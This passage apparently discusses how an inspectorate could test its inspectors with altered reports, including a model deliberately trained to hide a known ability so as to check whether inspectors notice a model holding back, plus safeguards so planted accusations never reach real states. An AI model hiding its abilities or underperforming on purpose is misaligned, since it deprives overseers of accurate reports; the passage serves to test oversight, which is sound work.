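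An inspectorate can use altered reports to measure only how well inspectors catch errors that the transcripts reveal. To test whether inspectors notice that the agents made too little effort, or that a model was holding back, the inspectorate would need a model with a known ability, which its staff had trained the model to hide. The transcripts might contain nothing wrong, so the inspectors would have to ask for further tests.

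Finally, a planted accusation must never reach the state it names. The inspectorate could use fictitious states and old models, and reveal each planted error as soon as the inspector has signed or rejected the report. The member states would have to agree to this testing in advance, since a leaked report of a breach could do damage before anyone explained that it was a test.
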